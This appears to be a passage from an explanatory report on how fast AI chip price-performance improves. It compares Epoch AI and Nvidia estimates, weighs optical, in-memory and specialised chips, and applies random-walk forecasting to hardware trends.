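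How fast the old technology was already improving was a simpler clue, and it was available in every case. Only 201 of the 1,757 technologies in the patent survey, or about 11%, have an estimated rate above the 36.5% a year that the researchers use for chips, and most of those depend on software. A new kind of chip would therefore have to improve unusually fast to beat the old one's rate, though 11% is not the probability that it would, because the technologies in the survey did not replace one another. Sailing ships, by contrast, improved so slowly that even 1.9% a year, the estimated rate of the slowest technology in the survey (mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment), would have been a large acceleration.

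## AI chips since the move to graphics processors

In the 2010s, people who trained neural networks moved from ordinary processors (CPUs) to graphics processors (GPUs), and then to chips designed mainly for AI. This move is another test of whether a new design speeds up progress. All of these chips use silicon transistors, so it was a change of design rather than a full technology transition, more like the new read heads in disk drives than the switch from vacuum tubes to transistors.

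### Why neural networks suit these chips

A neural network spends most of its computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each number in the result is a sum of products, and none of these sums depends on the others, so a chip can compute them all at once and Amdahl's law hardly limits the work. A CPU has relatively few cores, each able to handle varied instructions quickly, while a GPU has thousands of simpler cores that apply the same instruction to many numbers.

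Matrix units save more time and energy. Before a chip can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, said in his talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* that these steps use 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older manufacturing process. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding a third uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead takes 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. One matrix instruction does so much arithmetic that the overhead falls to about a fifth of the arithmetic's energy. Nvidia introduced matrix units, which it calls Tensor Cores, in 2017. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the first version did 64 multiplications and additions in each clock cycle.

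Shorter number formats help too. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors that would ruin many scientific calculations, so they can often use numbers of 16 binary digits (bits) or fewer instead of 32. In Dally's figures, a 16-bit multiplier takes up about a fifth of the area of a 32-bit one and uses less than a third as much energy. Shorter numbers also need less memory, and the chip can move more of them each second.

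### Estimates of speed and cost

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for these chips. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) estimates that speed at 16 bits grows by 36% a year. Its 2023 survey of AI chips covers speed and price at 32 bits, and a separate Epoch AI study covers the prices of 470 GPUs, most of them not bought for AI. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) covers leading datacentre chips. Epoch AI's newest estimate is weighted by spending.

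| Measure | Sample | Doubling time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit | AI chips | 2.3 years | – |
| Speed, 32-bit | 45 AI chips, 2010–23 | 2.3 years | 2.1–2.6 (90%) |
| Price-performance, 32-bit | 470 GPUs, 2006–21 | 2.5 years | 2.2–2.7 (95%) |
| Price-performance, 32-bit | 33 AI chips, 2010–23 | 2.1 years | 1.6–2.9 (90%) |
| Price-performance, leading chips | Datacentre GPUs, server included | about 2.6 years | – |
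| Price-performance, weighted by spending | 24 AI chips, early 2023 to late 2025 | 1.7 years | 1.4–2.3 (90%) |

The speed figures don't account for price, but Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release prices of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs doubled about every five years. The two 32-bit price-performance estimates are the easiest to compare, and their intervals overlap. Epoch AI suspects that AI chips seem to improve slightly faster partly because laboratories became more willing to pay for the best ones, so it prefers the figure of 2.5 years. The estimate for leading chips is close to that, even though it includes the cost of the server and uses a different price index. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, still gives 2.5 years for the period since the early 2010s.

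The spending-weighted rate of 49% a year is clearly higher than a doubling every 2.5 years, which is 32% a year. Shorter numbers can't explain the difference by themselves, because Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore has the same measured performance.

The timing explains more of the difference. Average performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money was going to Nvidia's H100. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to the next generation, Blackwell. The estimate therefore covers a period of slow growth and a period of fast growth, much like the pulses that Burg and Ausubel found in transistor density. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%.

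Trade policy also affected the average. In late 2024, buyers spent about $4 billion in one quarter on the H20, a chip for the Chinese market with a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without it, that quarter's average would have been about 9% higher. H20 sales had stopped by the end of 2025, which raised the average without any chip improving. The 49% figure shows what buyers got for their money in those three years, but it is weak evidence that the long-run rate has risen.

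### Growth at a fixed number format

The trend barely changed when AI chips arrived, if we compare only calculations at the same numerical precision. Epoch AI describes growth in 32-bit speed as regular for nearly two decades. In the larger study, 16-bit price-performance doubled every 2.3 years, which isn't significantly different from the 2.5 years at 32 bits. However, the 16-bit estimate is based on 91 GPUs, and its interval runs from 1.7 to 3.6 years.

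Progress looks less smooth when measured by individual chips. The next table shows the speed of Nvidia's top datacentre chips, in trillions of operations per second, from Epoch AI's list of chip specifications.

| Chip | Released | Ordinary 32-bit | Ordinary 16-bit | 16-bit matrix units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.9 | – | – |
| P100 | 2016 | 11 | 21 | – |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 31 | 120 |
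| A100 | 2020 | 19 | 78 | 310 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 130 | 990 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 80 | – | 2,500 |

Ordinary 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years from the K20X to the P100, but only every 3.3 years from then until Blackwell Ultra. In the three years after the H100, it rose by just 19%. This slowdown was Nvidia's choice rather than a physical limit, since AMD's MI300X reached 160 trillion operations per second in 2023, twice as many as Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia was using its silicon for matrix units instead. Chip designers also gave less priority to 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need but neural networks don't. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that its speed doubled only every 2.1 to 3.8 years, depending on the type of chip. The trend for a fixed format therefore depends partly on how much priority designers still give it.

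The matrix units brought a one-time jump in speed. On the V100, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers doubled the speed, and the matrix units then quadrupled it. The fastest 16-bit arithmetic on an Nvidia chip rose from 21 to 120 trillion operations per second in little more than a year.

After the jump, speed per chip also grew faster than before, but speed per piece of silicon grew at close to the old rate. From the V100 to Blackwell Ultra, the speed of 16-bit matrix arithmetic doubled every 1.9 years per chip and about every 2.4 years per piece of silicon. The rates differ because each Blackwell chip joins two large pieces of silicon, while the V100 had one. The second piece makes the chip faster, but it also costs money and uses power.

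Del Sozzo and colleagues found a much faster rate for Nvidia's datacentre chips, with speed doubling every 1.43 years at 16 bits and every 1.67 years at 32 bits. They criticise earlier studies for giving too much weight to rarely used chips and for separating matrix units from ordinary arithmetic. Firms that run neural networks use the matrix units, so this rate is a good measure of the progress they have experienced. But a single growth rate spreads the jump from matrix units over the whole period. In the table above, the doubling time at 16 bits is 1.4 years if we start from the P100, just before the jump, and 1.9 years if we start from the V100, just after it. Forecasters who extrapolate the faster rate are assuming that engineers will keep finding improvements as valuable as matrix units.

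The 36% estimate may include a little of the same effect. For Blackwell Ultra and some other chips, Epoch AI lists the same figure for ordinary 16-bit speed as for matrix units.

### How far shorter numbers can go

Epoch AI found that matrix units using 16-bit numbers are on average about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. They are about 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers and about 18 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. These averages come from few chips, and not every chip supports every format. At a rate of one doubling in speed every 2.3 years, an eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress and an 18-fold gain nearly ten.

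Chip makers can't repeat these jumps for long. As a rough rule, halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 makes it about eight times faster. Two more halvings would reduce each number to a single bit and make the chip at most another four times faster. Epoch AI thinks the industry had captured most of the easy gains by 2025.

Dally is more optimistic because better formats can make short numbers more accurate. Rounding to ordinary 4-bit integers can change a value by up to 33%, but a format that spaces the values logarithmically cuts this to 9%. Another method gives each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale. Nvidia's researchers used it in a small 4-bit test chip that did 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, with almost no loss of accuracy on a language model called BERT. Dally gives a figure of about 9 trillion for the H100 at 8 bits.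 The comparison exaggerates what a full-size chip would gain, because the test chip ran at a very low voltage and was far too small to be a product. These methods can make 4-bit arithmetic more widely useful, but they don't increase the number of times that number length can be halved.

Users also take time to adopt a new format. Epoch AI reports that past formats took three to four years to become widespread. A sudden jump in a chip's specifications can therefore appear in practice as several years of faster progress, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a lasting change in the rate of progress.

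### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

In 2018 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced "a new law" of faster progress. According to The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on*, he claimed a 25-fold gain in five years, or a doubling every 1.1 years, for simulations of molecules. People now use the name Huang's law for GPU progress in general, including at neural networks. Epoch AI found that the law strongly overstated the trend across 470 GPUs.

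The best-known figure for AI comes from a 2023 talk by Dally, who claimed that single chips had become 1,000 times faster at running trained neural networks in ten years, from about 4 trillion operations per second on the K20X to 4,000 trillion on the H100. The breakdown below is Nvidia's own, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter and simpler number formats | 16 |
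| Instructions that do more work at once, including matrix units | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing process | 2.5 |
| Sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero) | 2 |

The four factors multiply to 1,000. Without the number formats and sparsity, the gain is 31-fold, or a doubling about every two years. Sparsity doubles the chip's speed only if at least two numbers in each group of four are zero.

We can also split the same gain using Epoch AI's list of chip specifications. From the K20X to the H100, ordinary 32-bit speed rose 17-fold, doubling every 2.4 years. The H100's matrix units are about 15 times as fast as that when they use 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed again, and sparsity can double it once more. These factors also multiply to about 1,000. By this split, a steady trend supplied 17-fold and a series of jumps supplied the remaining 60-fold.

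The two versions disagree about manufacturing. At the rate Epoch AI measured, the number of transistors on an AI chip grows 11-fold in ten years, much more than Nvidia's factor of 2.5. Nvidia must therefore be counting much of what designers did with the extra transistors under number formats and instructions. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, Merritt uses the breakdown to argue that progress now depends more on ingenuity than on shrinking transistors. That conclusion depends partly on how Nvidia divided up the gain, since designers couldn't have fitted so many matrix units on a chip without the extra transistors.

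In a talk summarised in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally raised the claimed gain to 5,000-fold over 12 years, now counting 4-bit numbers and chips made from several pieces of silicon. That is five times the earlier figure. If 4-bit numbers doubled the speed and a second piece of silicon doubled it again, everything else contributed only about 25% in two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to Huang's law because it mixes number formats in this way. They calculate that the mixing nearly doubles the estimate of GPU progress, and they consider it implausible that formats could keep shrinking.

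### Compared with the CPU trend

Epoch AI compared its GPU data with a long-run estimate for CPUs by AI Impacts. CPU price-performance had grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, while the 470 GPUs in Epoch AI's dataset took 8.2 years to improve by the same factor. By this comparison, GPUs nearly matched the old trend. They improved more slowly than computers did between 1985 and 2006, when the cost of computing halved about once a year in Nordhaus's data. By the 2010s, though, CPU progress had slowed, and Coyle and Hampton found that computing costs were falling faster on GPUs.

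The two trends also describe different kinds of work. Much of the CPU record measures how fast a machine runs general programs, whereas the GPU figures are peak speeds from specification sheets for one kind of arithmetic. Epoch AI cites estimates that training a neural network uses 20% to 70% of a chip's peak speed, and that common supercomputer programs use only 5% to 20%. A GPU would reach an even smaller share of its peak speed on a program whose steps must run one after another.

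Neither of Epoch AI's data sets covers the switch from CPUs to GPUs. Its database of more than 180 AI chips leaves out CPUs, and its study of 470 GPUs starts in 2006, roughly when general-purpose computing on GPUs became practical. The similar growth rates show only that the new design didn't cause a large, lasting change in the pace of hardware progress. Neural networks could still have sped up a great deal when they moved to GPUs. To measure any such speedup, researchers would need to time the same neural network on successive CPUs and then on successive GPUs.

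Estimates of GPU progress also used to vary widely. Studies from 2018 and 2019 estimated that 32-bit price-performance doubled every 1.5 and 4.4 years. Epoch AI found errors in the data behind the 1.5-year estimate, which the researchers then corrected. It also noted that a 2019 estimate of 1.8 years for a type of 16-bit arithmetic was probably based on only nine record-setting chips.

### Memory and the chips of 2026

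Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. In Epoch AI's sample, memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second, doubled about every four years. If arithmetic speed doubles every 2.3 years, it grows about 20-fold in ten years, while bandwidth grows less than sixfold.

This matters most when a language model writes text, because the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory again for each new piece of a word. According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, a chip designed to do 200 to 300 operations for each byte it reads then does only one or two, unless it serves many users at once. The same analysis puts the gain from the A100 to Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, at 56-fold or more for arithmetic with short numbers and 11-fold for bandwidth. Part of the arithmetic gain probably comes from Rubin's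 shorter number formats.

Performance on real tasks can also grow faster than arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a new index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

It is too early to judge Rubin's price-performance from sales. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia had recently begun shipping Rubin but had recorded no revenue from it in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

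The sharp rise in memory prices in 2026 could offset some of the progress in chips. High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI, and was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. The spending-weighted series can't measure the effect of the price rise because it stops at the end of 2025 and uses one fixed price for most chips.

A rough calculation suggests how much a rise in memory prices might affect AI chip prices. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers spent about $53 billion on components in 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year in the spending-weighted data, so components made up roughly a quarter of the price, though the two totals don't cover exactly the same companies. The calculation assumes that memory is half of the component cost and that chip makers pass on only their extra costs. If memory doubled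 in price, chips would cost about 14% more, which would cancel less than half a year of progress at a doubling time of 2.5 years. If memory became five times as expensive, chips would cost about 54% more, cancelling about a year and a half of progress. Either increase would be a one-time setback rather than a slowdown in the rate of progress, and it could reverse when memory became cheaper.

### Better chips and more chips

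The total computing power that AI companies buy has grown much faster than the performance of each chip. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year. The rest of the growth comes from higher spending.

Epoch AI's quarterly figures cover a longer period and separate growth in spending from gains in performance per dollar. From early 2023 to late 2025, quarterly spending on the chips in its sample rose 16-fold after inflation, from about $3.8 billion to $60 billion. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold per quarter grew about 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for three quarters of that growth.

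Google's chips, which Broadcom helps supply, show the same split over a much shorter time. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful, because buyers were moving to a newer model.

Whole supercomputers provide a check on the long-run price trend. Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every 9 months and their cost every 13 months. Performance therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year and cost about 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar rose 33% a year, doubling every 2.4 years.

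## Forecasting the effect of a new kind of AI chip

Graphics processors and matrix units still use silicon transistors, but arrange them differently from earlier chips. Several companies now want to use light, memory cells or artificial neurons for part of the computation instead. A forecaster could expect such a chip to leave the trend in performance per dollar unchanged, to speed it up, or to arrive too late to prevent a slowdown.

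### The case for continuation

Kurzweil expects the trend to continue. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computing per dollar kept growing exponentially through every earlier change of technology.
2. Each technology slowed down as it used up its potential, and a new one took over.
3. Silicon will therefore have a successor that keeps up the growth.

Nordhaus's data support unbroken growth since 1945, but not in the century before, when costs barely fell. They don't fit the claim that old technologies slowed before new ones replaced them. The cost of computing was falling by about 45% a year in the decade before transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and the slowest postwar decade ended without a change of technology.

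The bigger weakness is that there are so few transitions. Kurzweil's five technologies have four transitions between them. One of these, from mechanical to electromechanical calculators, happened while costs were barely changing. Relays and vacuum tubes arrived so close together that Nordhaus can't separate their effects, and integrated circuits use the same kind of device as the individual transistors before them. Only the switch from tubes to transistors is a clear case of a new principle taking over while costs were already falling fast.

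A more generous count of past transitions doesn't help much. Suppose we treat electronic computers, transistors and integrated circuits as three transitions, two of which left the growth rate about the same. If we start by assuming that the long-run share of transitions that do so is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the chance that the next one will is (2 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 60%. The 95% range for that share runs from 19% to 93%, and even this is too narrow, because Nordhaus's data can't rule out large changes in the growth rate at the two transitions where it seemed steady.

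The list also leaves out cases where no successor technology appeared. When clock speeds stalled in 2004, for example, no new device got them rising again.

### The cases for faster and slower progress

A new chip with a higher ceiling will speed up progress only if it improves faster than silicon for many years, its gains reach the complete systems that people buy, and buyers switch in large numbers. The main objection to forecasting a speedup is that silicon already improves so fast. Only about 11% of the technologies in the MIT patent survey improve faster than chips, and most of the accelerations in other fields followed technologies that had been improving slowly.

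Anyone who forecasts slower progress is assuming that conventional chips are close to a limit, that engineers are running out of other ways to get more from them, and that no successor will be ready in time. Part of this is already plausible, since number formats can't shrink much further. But engineers have often found a new source of progress when an old one ran out. They added cores when clock speeds stalled, and AI work moved to graphics processors as improvements in ordinary processors slowed. A forecast of slower progress therefore has to include a reason why engineers won't find another source this time.

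The disagreement therefore depends a good deal on how ready the candidates are.

### Optical chips

An optical core holds a matrix in the settings of many small components. It encodes the input numbers in beams of light, and the multiplication happens as the light passes through the components. Electronics then measure the light and turn it back into numbers.

Optical chips are attractive because most of their energy goes into converting signals between electronics and light, and larger matrices need fewer conversions per multiplication. Multiplying an *N*×*N* matrix by a list of *N* numbers takes *N*² multiplications but only about 2*N* conversions. An 8×8 core therefore needs one conversion for every four multiplications, while a 128×128 core needs one for every 64.

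Those conversions are expensive, though. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, model the power of a converter as

power = constant × 2^(bits) × frequency

Each extra bit of precision doubles the power that conversion takes, so 8-bit conversion takes 16 times as much as 4-bit. Larger cores also lose more light, and a path that loses 90% of its light needs a laser ten times as strong as one that loses none.

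Zhu and colleagues simulated three optical designs, including the converters, lasers and memory, on two tasks with the same number of multiplications, about 2.1 million. In the first task, the matrix stayed fixed, as it does in much of a trained network. The second task was part of attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to others. In that task, both sets of numbers being multiplied change with every input.

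- A mesh of interferometers, which combine beams so that they reinforce or cancel each other, could not run attention at all. A CPU needs about 1.5 milliseconds to work out the settings for even a 12×12 matrix, and attention would require new settings constantly.
- A bank of tiny light-filtering rings could run both tasks. But brightness can't be negative, so handling positive and negative numbers takes about two to four times the hardware and energy.
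- A crossbar that sets both inputs with fast modulators used energy more efficiently than Nvidia's B200, one of the Blackwell chips.

The crossbar result is the best system-level evidence for optical computing, but it comes from a simulation. The speeds used for Nvidia's chips were the company's own peak figures, and Zhu had helped design the crossbar.

Working hardware is further behind. Science News' *New computer chips do math with light* reports that two companies published optical processors in *Nature* in April 2025. Lightmatter's processor ran an image-recognition network, a very small language model and Atari games. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), a review, gives its speed as 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electronic power, or 0.84 trillion per watt. (A table in the same review lists 65.5 trillion per watt, which is 78 times too high.) Lightelligence's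 processor had a delay of only 3 nanoseconds on an optimisation problem and reached 2.38 trillion per watt.

*Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) reports the claim that both photonic devices matched electronic chips in raw performance. That can't be true of the leading electronic chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists the B200 at 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 1,000 watts, which makes Lightmatter's processor about 3% as fast and 37% as energy-efficient. The comparison is a little unfair because Lightmatter's processor is a research device whose control chips used an older manufacturing process, and the number formats may differ, but neither could explain such a large gap in speed.

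In *A New Kind of Computer*, Lightmatter describes the processor as research rather than a product, and says it is now fully committed to connecting chips with light. The equipment it showed in October 2026 was for optical connections, according to Photonics Online's *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server* (2026). Patel and Singh likewise found that companies across the industry that set out to compute with light had their nearest market in communication.

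The German company Q.ANT is still trying to sell optical computing. In November 2026 it demonstrated its newest processor with a large language model, as Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* (2026) reports. The optical part performed Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies, while an AMD graphics processor ran alongside it. According to Astera's *Немецкая Q.ANT показала фотонный процессор для ускорения ИИ*, Q.ANT plans commercial systems for the second half of 2027, and independent tests have not yet confirmed any advantage in speed or energy.

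Jacobs's *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power* reports that Neurophos, a startup in Texas, projects 470 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for its chip at 1 to 2 kilowatts, about ten times the speed of Nvidia's Rubin. The chip's core would be a 1,000×1,000 matrix running 56 billion times a second. If we count multiplication and addition separately, one such matrix would do 112 quadrillion operations per second, about a quarter of the projected speed. The company expects most of the energy to go into conversions. ITC.ua's *Стартап створив оптичний процесор, удесятеро потужніший за NVIDIA Vera Rubin* says that the chip is still in testing and that volume production isn't expected before 2028.

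Some of the obstacles come from physics and won't disappear with better manufacturing. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) identifies several that arise from the behaviour of light and proposes hybrids of optical and electronic processors. Patel and Singh point out that there is no practical optical memory, so even a perfect optical multiplier would have to wait for electronic memory to supply its numbers.

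### Computing in memory, neuromorphic chips and specialised chips

Other designs aim to reduce the energy used to move data. On an older manufacturing process, reading 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, according to Patel and Singh, while an arithmetic operation on the processor takes only a few picojoules. The table gives some of the results they collected.

| Kind of chip | Result | What the result covers | Status |
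|---|---|---|---|
| Processor inside DRAM (Samsung) | About 1.6 times the speed of Nvidia's A100 on a model with 1.3 billion parameters | Only the steps that memory speed limits | Prototype |
| DRAM processor paired with a GPU (AttAcc) | Up to 2.8 times as fast on a model with 175 billion parameters | Whole system, in simulation | Research |
| Neuromorphic (SpikeGPT) | About a fifth of the energy | A model with at most 216 million parameters | Research |
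| Near-memory (IBM's NorthPole) | Up to 5 times the energy efficiency of the H100 | Image recognition | Moving toward production |
| Specialised for language models (Groq) | About 10 times the H100's speed for each user, with 70 billion parameters | A system of 576 chips | In production |

Samsung's memory chips have small arithmetic units next to the memory cells, where data moves four times as fast as it can leave the chip. The units take up room that could hold data, and they can't do heavy computation. Patel and Singh therefore expect them to work beside graphics processors and take over the steps that mostly read memory.

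Analog in-memory computing goes further by doing the arithmetic in the memory cells themselves. Each cell stores a number as its electrical conductance. A voltage across the cell produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up, so a grid of cells can multiply by a matrix without moving it out of memory. Like an optical core, the grid needs converters to turn its output back into digital numbers, and the resources they require rise steeply with precision. Patel and Singh describe research on analog memory devices as early-stage compared with digital chips.

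Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, which are inactive except when they send a brief pulse. A circuit that isn't sending a pulse uses little energy. Intel's Hala Point system has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, so size alone is no longer the obstacle. Neuromorphic chips are hard to use for language models because those models weren't designed to work with pulses. The largest pulse-based language models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the models in common use, and no neuromorphic chip can run a leading language model.

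Specialised chips give up flexibility for speed. Groq keeps a model's numbers in fast memory on the processors, but each chip holds only 230 megabytes, so one model needs hundreds of them. The tenfold gain is therefore in speed for each user and is little evidence about cost. Startups such as Etched and d-Matrix are designing chips for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

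The extreme version is a chip with one trained model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, wired permanently into its circuits. The chip would not need to read the parameters from memory, but it would still need to read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results computed from the text so far. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. By Patel and Singh's formula, its cache takes up 0.54 gigabytes for a text of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 17.2 gigabytes for one of 128,000. Hard-wiring would therefore cut memory traffic about 31-fold for the short text but only 1.9-fold for the long one.

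A hard-wired chip also can't run newer models. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AI+HW 2035*, observe that AI changes over months while hardware takes years to develop, so the chip could be out of date soon after it goes on sale. Such a chip makes most sense for a model that very many people will use unchanged for a long time. Some optical designs have the same drawback, because manufacturing fixes their weights.

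### From a better core to a better system

A core can be spectacular and still do little for the system around it. If a new core takes over a fraction *f* of a system's energy use and cuts that part by a factor of *k*, the whole system becomes more efficient by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f* / *k*)

Amdahl's law can be applied to energy. Suppose an optical core takes over work that uses 40% of a system's energy and cuts the energy for that work a hundredfold. The system still uses 60% of the original energy for everything else, plus 0.4% for the core, so its efficiency rises by a factor of 1 / 0.604, or about 1.66. At 40% growth a year, which is between Epoch AI's two main estimates for the price-performance of AI chips, that gain equals about 1.5 years of progress.

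| Share of energy the new core takes over | Cut in that share | Gain for the whole system | Years of progress at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5-fold | 1.47 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 100-fold | 1.66 | 1.5 |
| 40% | No energy at all | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 5-fold | 2.78 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 100-fold | 4.81 | 4.7 |

Doubling the core's share of the work helps far more than making the core another 20 times as efficient. Converters matter more when that share is large. If they reduce a hundredfold saving to a fivefold one, most of the benefit survives at a 40% share, but at an 80% share the gain falls from 4.81-fold to 2.78-fold.

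How many years of progress the gain represents also depends on the trend. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of AI chips doubles only every three years, and at that pace the 1.66-fold gain equals 2.2 years of progress. The gain matters less to a buyer who cares mainly about price, since energy is only part of what a system costs.

Speed has the same problem. When a language model writes for a single user, memory limits its speed to

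tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the model

The B200 can read 8 trillion bytes a second from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 billion bytes at 16 bits per parameter, and the chip has to read the whole model to generate each token, so the limit is 57 tokens a second. An optical core would speed up the arithmetic but wouldn't raise that limit. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would raise it fourfold without new hardware. The optical core would help more with training or with reading a long prompt, because the chip then uses each number many times after fetching it.

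### What a lasting change in the rate would take

The gain of 1.66 is a one-time jump in level. Afterwards the core uses less than 1% of the system's energy, so improving it further can have little effect. To keep growth above the old rate, engineers would have to move more work onto the new core every year or improve the memory, converters and connections faster than before.

The gains from moving more work to the new core would eventually run out. Suppose the rest of the system keeps improving by 40% a year and designers want 60%. The new core then has to supply an extra gain of 14% a year (1.6 / 1.4 = 1.14). After ten years the extra gain has to be 3.8-fold, which means the core must take over work that used 74% of the original energy and do it with a hundredth of the energy. After 20 years the extra gain has to be 14-fold, and the core must take over work that used 94%. Unless the core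 itself keeps getting better, the extra gain can never exceed a hundredfold, so growth returns to 40% after about 34 years at the latest. In practice it would return much sooner, because some of the work, such as storing data, can't move to the new core.

The new chip's share of spending matters just as much. Suppose it starts with the same performance per dollar as conventional chips and improves by 60% a year while they improve by 40%. After five years it offers almost twice their performance per dollar. But if it still gets only 10% of spending, average performance per dollar across all chips has grown by about 43% a year, which would be hard to distinguish from 40% in the data.

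Graphics processors still bring in about 80% of the revenue from AI chips, according to Patel and Singh. The alternatives share the remaining fifth, and most of that goes to chips that use ordinary digital electronics. If that entire fifth switched at once to a chip with twice the performance per dollar, average performance per dollar would rise by 20%, or about half a year of progress.

### Forecasting a trend as a random walk

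None of these calculations tells a forecaster how far a trend might wander even without a new technology. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a method for this. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y*(*t*) is the logarithm of cost in year *t*, *μ* is its average yearly change (negative if cost is falling), and *n*(*t*) is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The forecast for *τ* years ahead adds *μ* × *τ* to the logarithm of the latest cost.

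An ordinary trend line assumes that a bad year has no lasting effect and that cost soon returns to the line. In a random walk, a bad year sets the technology back for good, so the errors pile up. If *m* yearly changes are available for estimating *μ*, the variance of the forecast error is

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*² / *m*)

The *τ* term comes from future shocks. The *τ*² / *m* term comes from not knowing the true growth rate, and it is the larger of the two when the forecast covers a longer period than the past data.

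Farmer and Lafond tested the method by pretending to stand at past dates. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from only five yearly changes in cost. Squared errors grew with time in about the way the formula predicts, but they were roughly twice as large, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years bad ones. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond added a parameter *θ* and found that 0.63 matched the errors best. The variance then becomes

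*K*² / (1 + *θ*²) × [(1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ* / *m* + *θ*²) × (*τ* + *τ*² / *m*) − 2*θ*]

Their transistor data cover 38 years, with a *μ* of −0.50 and a *K* of 0.24. With these numbers, the formula gives the following forecasts for the price of a transistor.

| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in cost | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.0 to 2.7 |
| 5 | 12-fold | 2.8 to 53 |
| 10 | 150-fold | 16 to 1,400 |
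| 20 | 22,000-fold | 630 to 770,000 |

After ten years, the top of the forecast range is about 90 times the bottom, so the forecast fall in cost could arrive about four and a half years early or late. The range is this wide even though transistors had one of the longest records in the data. Observers often take a much smaller departure from the trend as proof that something has changed.

The method can also estimate the chance that one technology will overtake another. Suppose a new kind of chip offers half the performance per dollar of the old one but has improved by 60% a year for ten years, while the old one has improved by 40% a year. If both trends continued, the new chip would overtake the old one in 5.2 years. But if each has a *K* of 0.25 and their shocks are independent, the chance that the new chip is ahead after ten years is about 62%.

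Farmer and Lafond say that they did not model breaks in a trend. Their forecast errors include the breaks in their data, so the ranges allow for changes of the usual size and frequency. The ranges don't allow for a kind of change that is absent from those 53 records, because the method assumes that next year's shock comes from the same distribution as past shocks. For example, transistor prices give no evidence about whether anyone will get an optical computer to work.

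The method also adjusts slowly to a break in the trend. The estimate of *μ* depends only on the first and last costs in the data. If the growth rate changes permanently and the forecaster uses the last 16 years of data, the estimate moves a sixteenth of the way towards the new rate each year. With a shorter record, the estimate adjusts faster but is noisier.

The choice of technologies also makes progress look more dependable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which to drop. Even among the rest, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast when the forecast looked more than about 11 years ahead.

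### Physical limits of conventional chips

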